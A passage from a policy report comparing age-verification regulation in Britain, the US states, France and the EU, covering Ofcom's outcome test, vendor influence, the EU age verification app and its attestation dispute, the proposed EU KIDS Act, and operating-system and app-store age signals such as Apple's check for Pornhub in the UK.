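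These figures support the argument for leaving the method open. If Parliament had required photo ID in 2023, most of these adults would have had to use a method they evidently try to avoid. In a separate Ofcom survey, adults who had used online pornography were more comfortable with face and email estimation than with methods that verify age.

The four dating services provide the best evidence that a method's name is a poor guide to how well a check works. All of them used methods from Ofcom's list, but several ran face scans without a challenge age, and two had no liveness detection. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three dating apps with the widest reach, the same share as in May, before the duties began. The samples were small (193 teenagers in May and 118 in December), and a visit doesn't prove that the teenager got in. But average time on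 a single app ranged from one to four hours, which is hard to explain if the checks were stopping teenagers. The services began adding the missing safeguards after Ofcom contacted them.

An outcome test lets a regulator act on this kind of failure, but only after it happens. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, AVS had asked users to upload an adult's photo, a check that Ofcom found too easy for children to get round. AVS might have complied with a statute that only required "a photograph of the user's face".

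The Act also tests a narrower outcome than the one Parliament wanted. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each. About 8% visited a pornography service. Half of those reached only services with age checks and spent little time there, but the other half visited 121 services where the pornography was freely available. Each check can be highly effective and children can still find a site without one. Ofcom concluded that checks work on individual services but not yet across the sector. No wording about methods could fix that, because the gap comes from sites that have no age checks.

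### The American version

Most US states that restrict pornography sites use a much less detailed outcome test. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, counted 25 states with active laws in January 2026. Eighteen permit any "reasonable commercial method". But 16 name government-issued ID and 13 name digital ID, while only Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming name financial documents. At least nine of the 25 must therefore both name government ID and permit any reasonable commercial method.

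Liu and Scheffler's introduction describes the 16 states as requiring government ID, but their detailed survey treats it as one accepted option, which fits the statutes better. Some of the 18 laws are probably less open than the phrase "any reasonable commercial method" suggests. Liu and Scheffler also count 18 states that accept commercial systems based on transactional data or other databases, including Texas, whose wording seems to exclude face scans.

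The states were more definite about privacy than about accuracy, and many fixed a result for how data is handled while requiring only that the age check be "reasonable". Every state except Virginia included some privacy requirement. Eighteen prohibit sites or vendors from keeping personal information after the check, and five, including Texas, prohibit keeping it at any time.

A statute that names a method as acceptable works much like Germany's list of approved systems. It doesn't forbid other methods, but a site that uses one of them carries the legal risk.

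A site's managers might think that using a method the law doesn't name would save $50,000 a year, because it is cheaper and scares off fewer visitors. Their lawyer puts the chance of a court rejecting it at one in ten, and the cost of losing at $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so the site buys ID scanning. It may do so even if everyone involved in the decision believes the other method is better at stopping children. The burden falls on the adults who have to upload their driving licences, and they have no say in the decision.

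The effect probably grows over time. Once most sites scan documents, a court deciding what is commercially reasonable may look at what most sites do. Vendors will also invest in the methods that sites are buying.

Britain has a milder form of the same problem. The 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample relied almost entirely on the seven listed methods. The only unlisted method was a check on how long a user had held an account, which one service used alongside listed methods. Six months is too short to tell whether the list held other methods back or already covered everything worth buying. But the list was long and included cheap and private options, and users spread themselves across several methods. If a regulator names acceptable methods, a long list does less harm than one headed by government ID.

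The Supreme Court has settled that states may pass such laws. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, it upheld the Texas statute by six votes to three. The majority held that the law burdens adults' speech only incidentally, and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one that had defeated a federal law on indecent material in 1997. As Liu and Scheffler explain, the law must serve a state interest that would be achieved less effectively without it, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court didn't decide which products are good enough. Because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive option, states have less constitutional reason to name the less intrusive methods.

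### Vendors as the practical rule-makers

Critics of open wording say that if the legislature and the regulator don't write the detailed rules, the vendors will. Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026) reported in April that most US age verification laws require only that the technology be "commercially reasonable", that dozens of vendors have entered the market, and that companies worried about legal risk turn to them as "de facto guides". Many of the vendors started out checking customers' identities for banks, so they already had document scanning to sell.

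Their interviews with Bloomberg Government show what this guidance covers. Roman Karachinsky of Incode, an identity-verification firm, said that a method's effectiveness trades off against privacy and that companies generally look for a balance. Rivka Gewirtz Little of Socure, another such firm, called the amount of friction that users face a business decision. But the legislature was supposed to decide how many children may get past the check and how much adults must reveal to stop them. Under a vague statute, a website and its supplier decide this during a sale, and they need not tell anyone else what they chose.

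Some vendors want regulators to be more specific. Julie Dawson of Yoti, the face-estimation company, said that regulators had started out wanting to encourage innovation, but that other sectors had already tested much of the technology. She asked for "more granularity", with regulators examining each method for circumvention, privacy, fairness and security and then setting some parameters. Dawson also co-chairs the trade body that praised Ofcom for its neutral approach. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator can accept many methods and still state how well each must perform. Yoti would also benefit, because it has published test results and a precise threshold would shut out rivals that do worse. That is a reason to look carefully at any numbers it proposes, but not to reject the request.

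Britain avoids part of this problem because Ofcom has written criteria and can demand evidence. But vendors still do much of the measuring. In Ofcom's sample, 13 services said their vendors carried out the accuracy tests, and 15 relied on vendors for monitoring, typically through dashboards and regular reports. Ofcom had asked for a challenge age, but two pornography services used face-scan products without one, so in practice the services were applying a different rule. One described its product as a "no threshold model", and the other said its product used several layers of AI. Ofcom has since told sites to carry out regular checks on their vendors.

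Vendors and sites also blame each other. The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that tricks such as fake driving licences usually work only where a site has disabled or weakened the safeguards. That may well be true, but an outcome test makes the site responsible whether the fault is its own or its vendor's, so it has a reason to ask the vendor difficult questions. The US statutes create the same incentive on paper, but a site can't tell what answers would satisfy the state.

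Ofcom itself has asked for clearer law. After the government announced the under-16 ban, Griffiths (2026), in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, wrote that the Act's first year had shown that clear law makes compliance and enforcement easier. He encouraged ministers to make the new regulations as specific as possible, particularly about which services they cover. Ofcom may want the law to specify who must check but leave the method open, and those aims are compatible.

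### Does open wording let new methods in?

Supporters of open wording reply that more detail would lock in today's methods, an objection also raised against binding minimums. Ofcom expects its list to grow as the technology develops, and Parliament requires it to keep the guidance for publishers under review. Germany's regulator took nearly two decades to accept face estimation without a document. Ofcom's list included it from the start, and Biometric Update considered this a win for the industry in *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement*.

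The under-16 ban also shows how quickly a regulator can adapt an open test. In June 2026 the technology secretary wrote to Ofcom (DSIT's *June progress statement*) to ask what highly effective checks look like at 16 and what new methods were emerging. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. New York, by contrast, took about two years to turn its Act into final rules.

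But fewer methods work for checking that someone is 16 than for checking that they are 18. Credit cards and unfiltered phone contracts can show that someone is an adult, but a 16-year-old can't have either. According to Telecompaper, the recommended methods include photo ID, so 16- and 17-year-olds without any will probably have to get some. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that many adults will have to prove their age too. Leaving the method open doesn't protect people from having to show documents if little else works at their age.

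Open wording can also let in methods that don't work. Some large social media services rely on models that guess a user's age from their activity. (Ofcom reserves the word "inference" for these models and calls the email check "estimation", but this report counts both as inference.) Ofcom left the models off its list, but the law didn't prohibit them. Ofcom compared the number of users that four of these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower, though part of the gap may come from logged-out visitors, whom only Ofcom counted. Ofcom has now told services to replace or supplement the models unless the services can show with reliable evidence that the models are highly effective.

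Ofcom in effect allows any method, but a company that wants to use an unlisted one has to prove that it works. That is a reasonable rule for a regulator worried about children, and a large platform can afford the proof. A small vendor with a new idea may not be able to, especially when Ofcom hasn't said what score would be good enough. A published test and pass mark might make it easier for that vendor to enter the market. Ofcom could publish both without naming any method, and its main reason for not doing so in January 2025 was that testing methods and standards were not ready.

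## The case for a public specification and a public app

Ofcom's criteria and New York's error limits both leave private companies to design the age check, run it and hold the data it produces. People who favour a public specification want the state to do more, because it registers births and issues passports and so already holds the records that establish a person's age. They argue that a government could confirm someone's age for free, while a vendor that scans passports for websites charges for the check and collects a copy of the passport.

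On this view, the state should specify how an age check must work, including what each party may learn, and publish the design so that anyone can build to it. If companies still don't supply good software, the state should. An adult's access to a lawful website then wouldn't depend on a vendor's prices, its data practices or whether the vendor stays in business. France has written such a specification, and the European Commission has written one and paid for an app to go with it.

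### France's double-anonymity rule

A French law of May 2024 directed Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online media, to set technical requirements for age checks on pornography sites. Arcom published its benchmark that October and can fine or block sites that don't meet it.

Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, compare the benchmark with the rules in Germany, Italy, the UK and the EU. A French site may accept a digital identity, an uploaded document, a face scan, a credit card (which Arcom allowed only as a stopgap) or an in-person check. The benchmark doesn't include the email and mobile network checks on Ofcom's list. The site can't carry out the check itself or attach the result to the user's account.

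The site must also offer at least one option with double anonymity, where the site doesn't learn who the user is and the checker doesn't learn which site the user is visiting. Suppose a woman in Lyon visits a pornography site that uses an ordinary outside vendor. She photographs her identity card on the vendor's page, and the vendor tells the site that she is an adult. The site never sees her name, but the vendor knows both her name and which site sent her. If many sites use that vendor, it can compile a list of her visits. With double anonymity, she gets a proof of age without saying what it is for, then shows it to the site.

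Arcom had reason not to leave age checks to the market. In 2015 hackers stole the details of roughly 36 million users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and a year later a breach at the FriendFinder Network exposed more than 412 million accounts. A similar leak that included an age-check vendor's files could also expose names and identity documents. But, as in Britain, sites have little reason to pay for a more private check. Lavermicocca and colleagues also cite investigations of commercial age checks on European pornography sites, which found selfie videos streaming to outside parties and a checker under the same corporate control as the sites.

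The benchmark is therefore a design standard for who learns what, and it leaves the rest fairly open. Arcom didn't make double anonymity the only option, so an adult without the right phone or document can still use another method.

The weakness is that sites must offer the private option but users don't have to choose it. Most British users of pornography sites chose a face scan and hardly any chose a digital identity service, so many French adults will probably also choose the quickest option. Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a vendor provides double anonymity. As Lavermicocca and colleagues point out, it depends on every company in a complicated chain keeping its promises, and French sites still buy their checks from private companies.

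### How the EU app works

The Commission hired two companies, Scytales and T-Systems, to write an open-source app whose code anyone can inspect. It published the first version, with a technical specification, in July 2025 and declared the app feature-ready in April 2026. The Commission calls the package a blueprint, which a national government or a company adapts, so a French user would install a French version.

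The European Commission's *Age Verification Solution Technical Specification* describes the app as an interim solution until the EU Digital Identity Wallets are available. These wallets are phone apps that store official identity data. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one by the end of 2026, free of charge and voluntary for users. The age verification app uses the same technical design, so a government can later build the age check into its wallet.

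A user first proves their age once. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* (2026) lists the ways to do this: a biometric passport or identity card, a national digital ID, an app that already knows the customer, such as a bank's, or a visit to somewhere like a post office. An approved public or private proof provider then sends the phone a signed statement that the holder is over 18, or over another threshold such as 13, 15 or 65. After that, the provider and the app stop communicating.

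The phone stores the statement but not the passport or the date of birth. It also creates a secret key inside a protected chip, and the statement works only with that key. The key can't leave the chip, so a copy of the statement is useless on a friend's phone.

When a site asks for proof of age, the user approves the request in the app. Someone browsing on a laptop scans a QR code with the phone. In the basic version, the site sends a random number and the phone signs it with the secret key, which shows that the answer is fresh and comes from the phone that received the statement. As AVPA explains, the site must then check the provider's signature with the provider's public key, which it gets from an official EU list. Each site must run its own checking software, so no central server handles every request.

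The basic exchange has a privacy flaw, because the site receives a signature and a key that belong to one particular statement. The European Commission therefore revised the specification in August 2026 to make zero-knowledge proofs mandatory, with the basic exchange as a fallback. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone proves to the site that it holds a validly signed statement and the matching key without revealing either.

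| Who | What they learn from a zero-knowledge proof | What they learn from the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The site | The visitor is over the age limit | The same, plus a signature and key it would recognise again |
| Two sites comparing records | Nothing about whether they had the same visitor | That they had the same visitor, if the phone reused the statement |
| The proof provider | Who asked for a proof, but not where they used it | The same, unless a site passes back the signature |

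The site will normally also learn which provider signed the statement, since it has to look up that provider's key, and this may reveal the visitor's country. The fallback, in which an app uses each statement only once, matters more. It stops two sites from matching their records, but not a site and a provider. Double anonymity then depends on the site and the provider not cooperating, and Arcom's rule exists because promises not to cooperate are hard to check.

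The app can't check who is holding the phone once it is unlocked, so a parent or an older brother can still unlock it for a child. An adult could also offer to scan QR codes for strangers. Lavermicocca and colleagues count such resellers among the likely attackers on any age-check system. Zero-knowledge proofs make them harder to catch, because no site can detect that one phone has been used to pass age checks for five hundred people.

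Few Europeans have been able to try the app. The European Commission's *Establishing a common framework for EU wide Age Verification technologies* (2026), a Recommendation from April, urges member states to make a version available by 31 December 2026. It is not binding, and PPC Land notes that countries that miss the date face no fine. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are running pilots. In November the Commission updated its developer site with instructions for testing with the Danish and French versions, but the site still described all seven countries as piloting.

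Some companies that sell age checks doubt that the app was worth building. Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won't depend on Google, Apple* reports that, at a 2025 industry summit in Amsterdam, some suggested the Commission should spend public money on a problem that existing products didn't already solve. They have an interest in saying so, but private companies can use the same cryptography. Germany's Sparkasse savings banks and Google announced an age check with zero-knowledge proofs two weeks before the Commission published its blueprint. In that arrangement, though, the proof passes through Google's software. The best argument for a public app is therefore much more about who controls access than about better privacy technology.

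### The app as a yardstick for other methods

The Commission released the blueprint in July 2025 alongside its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms, so those platforms have good reason to follow them. The Commission has preliminarily found that four pornography platforms failed to protect minors.

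Under the guidelines, platforms should use age verification if they offer pornography, gambling, or anything with a legal minimum age. They don't have to use the EU app, which the guidelines present as an example of compliance and a reference standard for checks that run on the user's device. They may choose another method if it is accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory.

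Four of these criteria resemble Ofcom's and, like Ofcom's, have no numerical thresholds. Ofcom has no counterpart to non-intrusiveness and leaves privacy mostly to data protection law, whereas in the EU a method that collects too much data fails the age-check criteria. This requirement could allow a free public app to change the market. A vendor that photographs passports may match the app on accuracy, but it will struggle to justify collecting the photograph when the app can simply report whether a user is old enough.

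The app isn't clearly the best option on every criterion, though. Its user needs a suitable smartphone, plus an official document, a bank account or a nearby place that does the check in person. A face scan can be done on a borrowed laptop and excludes fewer people, so a vendor could reasonably argue that it discriminates less.

The April 2026 Recommendation gives the app a further advantage. It defines age verification as a method that relies on "electronic identification means", which on a plain reading excludes a photograph of a driving licence. It also sets out plans for two official lists, one of approved apps and one of approved proof providers, and the Commission will state whether the listed providers' solutions meet the five criteria. A platform that uses a listed product will be able to cite that statement, much as a German site can cite the KJM's list, while other platforms will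 have to argue that their products meet the criteria.

The Recommendation also encourages member states to "mandate the use of age verification methods" that conform to the EU scheme. But it also says national laws can't impose extra age-verification duties on online platforms, because the Digital Services Act already regulates this area. That seems to leave member states nothing to mandate, except perhaps for services that aren't platforms.

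Private companies may apply to join both lists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission’s Approach to Age Verification* reads the Recommendation as admitting only providers based in the EU, but the text opens the lists to "other public or private organisations" and doesn't state that condition. If the Forum is right about what the Commission intends, American identity firms would have to set up in the EU or lose the advantage of a listing.

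The Commission has too many roles. It wrote the specification, paid for the app, will keep the lists, and decides whether the largest platforms comply. In the Recommendation, it calls its own product "the most effective technical solution currently available" without citing a comparison with any other. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions that people found security flaws in the app soon after its April launch. Flaws are normal in new software, and open code makes them easier to find, but an app used to judge other products needs independent testing at least as much as they do. The Commission did ask member states to submit their national versions to outside security review.

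### The KIDS Act proposal

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation, the EU KIDS Act, that would give age checks a much larger role. It would apply directly in all member states. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, and Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, describe its age limits for social networks and video-sharing platforms:

| Age | Access |
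|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account of their own. A parent may open limited access, from age 3, to video services designed for younger children, for up to an hour a day |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with vetted contacts and at most an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account without a parent's permission under the Act, with protective settings |

The age limit of 15 would apply to services with at least one risky feature, such as livestreaming to strangers or recommendations based on profiling. Dreyer, a media-law researcher at the Leibniz Institute in Hamburg, notes that every large platform has at least one such feature and that small platforms get no exemption. He adds that the proposal would not change data protection law, so a 15-year-old in Germany would still need a parent's consent to the processing of their data.

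The design duties apply to more services than the age limits do. They cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, general-purpose chatbots and AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner). A few provisions also apply to operating system makers, as some US state laws do. The proposal does not cover messaging services, which surprises Dreyer because much of the risk of unwanted contact arises there. It exempts non-profit encyclopedias, educational repositories, open-source platforms and public services.

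Galissaire explains that services must apply the protections to all users except those whom age assurance has shown to be over 18. An adult who wants a chatbot without the restrictions meant for children would therefore have to prove their age. AI companies have little say in this, because the duty applies to the product regardless of how many children use it. If Parliament and the member states adopt this duty, a public age-check app would matter to ordinary users of AI as well as to visitors to pornography sites.

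Platforms would have to verify the age of anyone opening a new account. They would have six months to check whether existing users are under 15, and would then have to deactivate any account whose holder's age they couldn't establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly certain of the holder's age, for instance because the account was old enough or had a credit card on file. So the Commission accepts age inference for existing users, even though its guidelines ask for verification where the law sets a minimum age.

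Accounts of the EU app's role conflict. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that integrating the app would be one acceptable method for platforms. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that online services and app stores would have to deploy it. Both could be right if every service must accept the app but may also offer other methods. Vendors would have to compete with a free product either way, but if services must deploy the app, every customer would already have it. Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the proposal treats the identity wallets as the long-term layer for verification, which suggests that they will eventually absorb the standalone app.

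Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complained to Smalley that the proposal leaves the technical, security and accreditation standards to later acts of the Commission. That makes the standards easier to update, but legislators would be voting for compulsory checks before anyone had settled the error rates, the privacy design or the rules for approving phones.

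Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, objected that adults would have to hand over identity documents and own a smartphone to open a social media account. He is right about the phone if platforms can offer only the app and the wallets. Allowing other methods would weaken his objection, though age checks would probably still usually start with documents.

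The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, agree on a text. The Commission took comments until 26 November 2026 and will summarise them for both institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Smalley thinks the proposal has a significant chance of becoming law because European governments broadly support social media limits for young teenagers.

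### The dispute over Google, Apple and the phone

A public app still runs on a phone made by a private company. Device attestation, a cryptographic statement that a device and app are genuine, gives the project assurance that nobody has tampered with the app or copied its proofs. The dispute has been about whose attestations to accept.

Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check with Google that it came unaltered from the Play Store and that the phone runs a version of Android that Google has licensed. Apple's App Attest does a similar job for iPhones. In July 2025 a note published with the EU app's Android code listed both among the features of future versions.

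A Reddit user noticed the note, and Biometric Update explained that users would need a Google account and a Google-licensed system. GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android, would fail the check, as would other independent versions, even if the user had compiled the app from the Commission's published code. Critics also pointed out that the Commission was pursuing Google for anticompetitive conduct at the time.

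heise online's *Too much Google* went further and reported that the first Android version already relied on Play Integrity. The note that Biometric Update quotes describes the service as a later addition, so this was probably an overstatement. The developers said that the early code only demonstrated the process. The objection was to a plan, but the plan was in writing.

Daniel Micay, a GrapheneOS developer, proposed hardware attestation as an alternative. On most Android phones, a protected chip can sign a statement about the keys it holds and the operating system the phone started with. Whoever receives the statement can decide to trust GrapheneOS without asking Google's servers. Micay says this method is harder to fool than Play Integrity and works on every device that launched with Android 8 or later and still gets security patches. He has an interest in the outcome, but the app's developer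 soon accepted the method in principle. Google would still have a role, because the chip's signature normally traces back to a key that Google controls. Somebody would also have to draw up the list of trusted operating systems.

Anna Seddigh, a co-founder of Scytales, told the Dutch news site Tweakers that Play Integrity was one of several ways national apps could check a device. She said the project would likely support key attestation, the kind of method Micay had in mind. The developers replaced the reference to Play Integrity in the documentation with a general security standard for mobile apps. Some critics wanted an explicit ban on requiring Google's service but didn't get one. When the Commission issued its Recommendation in April 2026, PPC Land found nothing in the documents to show whether the finished app still depended on Google.

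The argument restarted that summer, when a user complained on the project's GitHub page that tying proofs to particular hardware would shut out open systems. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) quotes a maintainer's reply that hardware-bound attestation is "a requirement of this project, not an implementation detail". The project invited other designs and promised to publish a threat model (an analysis of the attacks a system has to withstand), which came out in August.

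The reply is compatible with what Seddigh had said, though it sounds like a retreat. Linuxiac explains that the specification requires an app to keep its keys in protected hardware if the phone has it. The specification doesn't require Play Integrity, App Attest or a check for modified phones, and leaves those to whoever deploys each national version. A phone running GrapheneOS can keep a key in a protected chip and still fail Play Integrity. Linuxiac adds that the maintainer's wording leaves it unclear how strict the real apps will be.

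The Commission's list of approved apps is a separate barrier. Proof providers should issue proofs only to apps on the list, so a volunteer who compiles the public code can run the app but can't obtain a real proof. This restriction is easier to defend, because if any modified app could get a proof, somebody would soon write one that shares its owner's proof with anyone who asks.

The critics have shown that the 2025 plan would have let Google decide who could use a public service, and that the project had a workable alternative. The Danish and French versions have only just reached outside testers, so the critics haven't shown that any national app will shut them out. The project has given a good reason for tying each proof to a chip, since one adult could otherwise hand out copies, but not for letting a government require Google's or Apple's approval. Seddigh's assurance that other methods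 would be available doesn't oblige any government to use them.

The Commission could settle most of this by adding one line to the specification that requires every national app to accept hardware attestation from independent operating systems that meet published security criteria. Until then, each of the 27 governments can decide which attestation services its app accepts, and Google's and Apple's are the easiest to enable.

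## The case for checking age in operating systems and app stores

Some companies and campaigners want Apple, Google or Microsoft to establish a user's age once, on the device or in the app store, and every site and app to rely on the result. Critics of the EU app, by contrast, feared that Google and Apple would end up deciding which phones could carry a proof of age.

Aylo, the Canadian company that owns Pornhub, is the most prominent supporter of device-level age checks. *Protecting Minors Online* (Cooke and Bain, 2025) proposed such a check to a workshop of internet standards bodies on behalf of Aylo and its private equity owner. Aylo later wrote to Apple, Google and Microsoft asking them to support these checks, according to Biometric Update's *Aylo continues to argue site level age verification is ineffective*.

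Large social media companies want something similar in app stores. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued since 2023 that parents should approve a teenager's downloads in the app store instead of dealing with each app. Deseret News (2026) reports that X and other supporters of Utah's app-store law urged more states to copy it, while Apple and Google lobbied hard against it. All these companies want someone else to have the duty to check age, which is a reason to look closely at how such a system would work.

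### One check in place of many

*Device-Based Age Assurance* (2024), a white paper from the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), sets out the argument in detail. An adult who uses six age-restricted sites may have to prove their age to six checkers. The checkers vary in how securely they store the data and how reliably they delete it, and each is another target for thieves. With a device check, the adult would hand over the information once, to a company that many people already trust with their data. Sites would get the same kind of answer about every visitor and would not have to choose a vendor.

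The enforcement argument is partly that law-abiding sites lose visitors when they add age checks. Biometric Update reports that Pornhub lost nearly 80% of its British users after the Online Safety Act's checks began in July 2025, though some of them were presumably children and others were adults using a virtual private network. If a phone could confirm an adult's age in the background, a law-abiding site would have much less to lose. A regulator could also concentrate on a few large companies within its reach instead of pursuing thousands of sites abroad.

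A single age check cuts the number of disclosures from six to one for somebody who visits six age-restricted sites, but adds a disclosure for somebody who visits none. Under a law that covers every app, many people could be in the second group. Writing for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, Perrino (2026) says in *Safety Over Bans* that Texans could have to show government ID before downloading an app to clock in at work or check the weather.

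### Signals and filters

ICMEC describes a system with three steps:

1. When a user activates a device, the operating system checks their age by "commercially reasonable methods" and stores the result, for instance on the device itself.
2. Each website with a legal duty to check ages connects to the operating system through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program request data from another. The operating system's maker has to approve the connection.
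3. When the user visits, the site requests their age. The device returns the exact age or a range, such as 18 and over, and the site decides whether to let them in.

This design still requires policing thousands of sites, because a foreign site that never requests the signal can show pornography to anyone. The full enforcement benefit requires the phone itself to block adult sites until its owner proves their age, since that also works on sites that ignore the law. But the operating system's maker then has to decide which sites count as adult, and its mistakes could block lawful ones.

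An app store can send an age range to an app's developer and also block the download, but it can't control what people open in a browser.

### California, Utah and Texas

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, puts the main duty on operating systems. The legislature amended it in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Utah and Texas have each passed an App Store Accountability Act that puts the main duty on app stores.

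| | California | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the age | Operating system provider | App store | App store |
| How | Asks the account holder for a birth date or age | "Commercially available" methods | "Commercially reasonable methods" |
| What parents do | Enter the child's age | Consent on behalf of under-18s | Link the child's account to theirs and approve downloads and purchases |
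| What developers do | Request the signal and treat it as the main evidence of age | Check ages using the store's information and their own data | Give each app an age rating and process the store's age information |
| Status in December 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Main duties postponed to 6 May 2027 | In force during an appeal |

All three laws use the same four age groups (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over), as Compliance Hub shows for Utah and Texas.

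Suppose a 15-year-old wants to install a chat app. In Texas, the store has to establish her age, link her account to a parent's and wait for the parent to agree. California's law, which takes effect in January, doesn't require a parent's agreement. Instead, when she launches the app, its developer has to request a signal of her age group. The signal will show that she is between 13 and 15 if whoever set up the phone entered the right birth date. Even if the developer ignores the signal, the law treats it as having "actual knowledge" of her age group. This matters because some child-protection laws apply only to companies that know they are dealing with a child. The federal children's privacy law, for example, covers general-audience services only if they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

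The developer must use the signal to comply with the laws that apply. If it has clear and convincing information of its own that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead. The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent failure affecting 100,000 children could cost up to $250 million. But an operating system provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for a wrong signal.

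The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis for legislators, defends an age signal from the device as the best available compromise. It argues that asking for a birthday on each site does not keep minors out, that checking identity documents would send them to dozens of platforms and exclude the many teenagers who have none, and that software that estimates age is least reliable around the ages that matter. But California's signal also starts with a birthday that somebody types in, and the Act assumes, without any check, that an adult sets up the device. Biometric Update's *Age assurance proposals show healthy policy activity but suffer from omissions* points out that a 15-year-old with a new phone can enter a false date. On its own, such a signal would count as ineffective under ISO/IEC's standard.

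According to Biometric Update, Richard Sill of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, considers self-declaration a strength because it requires no identity document and the user's data never leaves the device in identifiable form. Sill would also make the signal optional for parents. California's system probably suits families who set up their children's phones and want apps to respect the age they enter. It won't do much to stop a teenager from claiming to be older.

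Utah and Texas require real checks, but their wording leaves the same gap as the Texas pornography law. Here, Apple and Google will largely decide what is commercially reasonable for their own stores. They also control the technical form of the age signal. California names no technical standard and requires only a "reasonably consistent" API. Both companies introduced their own APIs in response to the Texas law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*. So developers may get one set of age groups but will have to fetch it in at least two ways.

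### The court cases

A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, a week before it was due to take effect, and compared it to making every bookstore check its customers' ages at the door. On 4 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, put the judge's injunction on hold. Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026) reports that the judges thought Texas would probably win.

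The *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, urged the justices to intervene. It objected that Texas had turned private app stores into "government-mandated gatekeepers", and that the appeals court had treated much of the internet as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 6 July shows that the Court refused to block the law, but gives no reasons.

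The Fifth Circuit heard full argument on 4 August. The parties disputed whether an app store has a bookstore's free-speech rights or is more like a shopping mall, and the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to the lower court (Swift, 2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*). The court appears not to have ruled since.

Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025. A year later the state postponed the law's main duties, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, agreed to drop its lawsuit. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* explains that private lawsuits now enforce the Act, so companies may have to wait until someone sues under the Act before they can challenge it again. Louisiana and Alabama have similar laws, and Alabama's takes effect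 on 1 January 2027, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

None of these laws gives Aylo the system it wants, because they cover apps and people usually reach Pornhub through a browser. California came close with an April draft of its amendments, which would have made browsers pass the age signal to websites with a legal duty to check ages. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that websites have no uniform way to carry out such duties. The EFF, a digital rights group, opposed extending the system to browsers or websites. Legislators removed the website and browser duties, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). A developer's knowledge of a user's age carries over to its own website when the user logs in there from the same device, but a site without an app gets no signal.

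### Pornhub's return to British iPhones

The first large test of a device check for pornography took place in Britain, although no law required the check. Aylo largely closed Pornhub to British users in February 2026, saying it wouldn't take part in a "failed system". Then Apple released iOS 26.4, which prompts British users to confirm they are 18 or over. Apple looks at how long they have had their account or whether they have registered a payment card, or it scans a photo ID. Safari, the iPhone's browser, blocks adult sites until the user passes.

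Around the start of May, Pornhub reopened in the UK to iPhone users whose age Apple had confirmed. Alex Kekesi of Aylo calls Apple's system "a major first step towards a global solution" in Biometric Update's *Pornhub returns to UK, but only for iOS users*.

The Age Verification Providers Association's *Pornhub's access for Apple users in the UK* (2026) argues that the arrangement doesn't clearly comply with the Online Safety Act. The Act requires Pornhub to show that its checks meet Ofcom's four criteria, but Pornhub doesn't appear to receive any authenticated message from Apple. Apple's Declared Age Range API works only with apps. Apple also supports a method that could send websites signed proofs of age with the user's consent, but Pornhub doesn't seem to use it.

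The association suspects that Pornhub relies on signs that a visitor is using an up-to-date iPhone. The reasoning would be that if a British iPhone running iOS 26.4 can open Pornhub, Apple must have lifted the filter, so the owner must be an adult. But a browser's description of itself is easy to fake, so a teenager could make a laptop's browser present itself as an iPhone's and never encounter Apple's filter. Even on a real iPhone, Pornhub can't tell whether the person holding it is the adult whom Apple checked.

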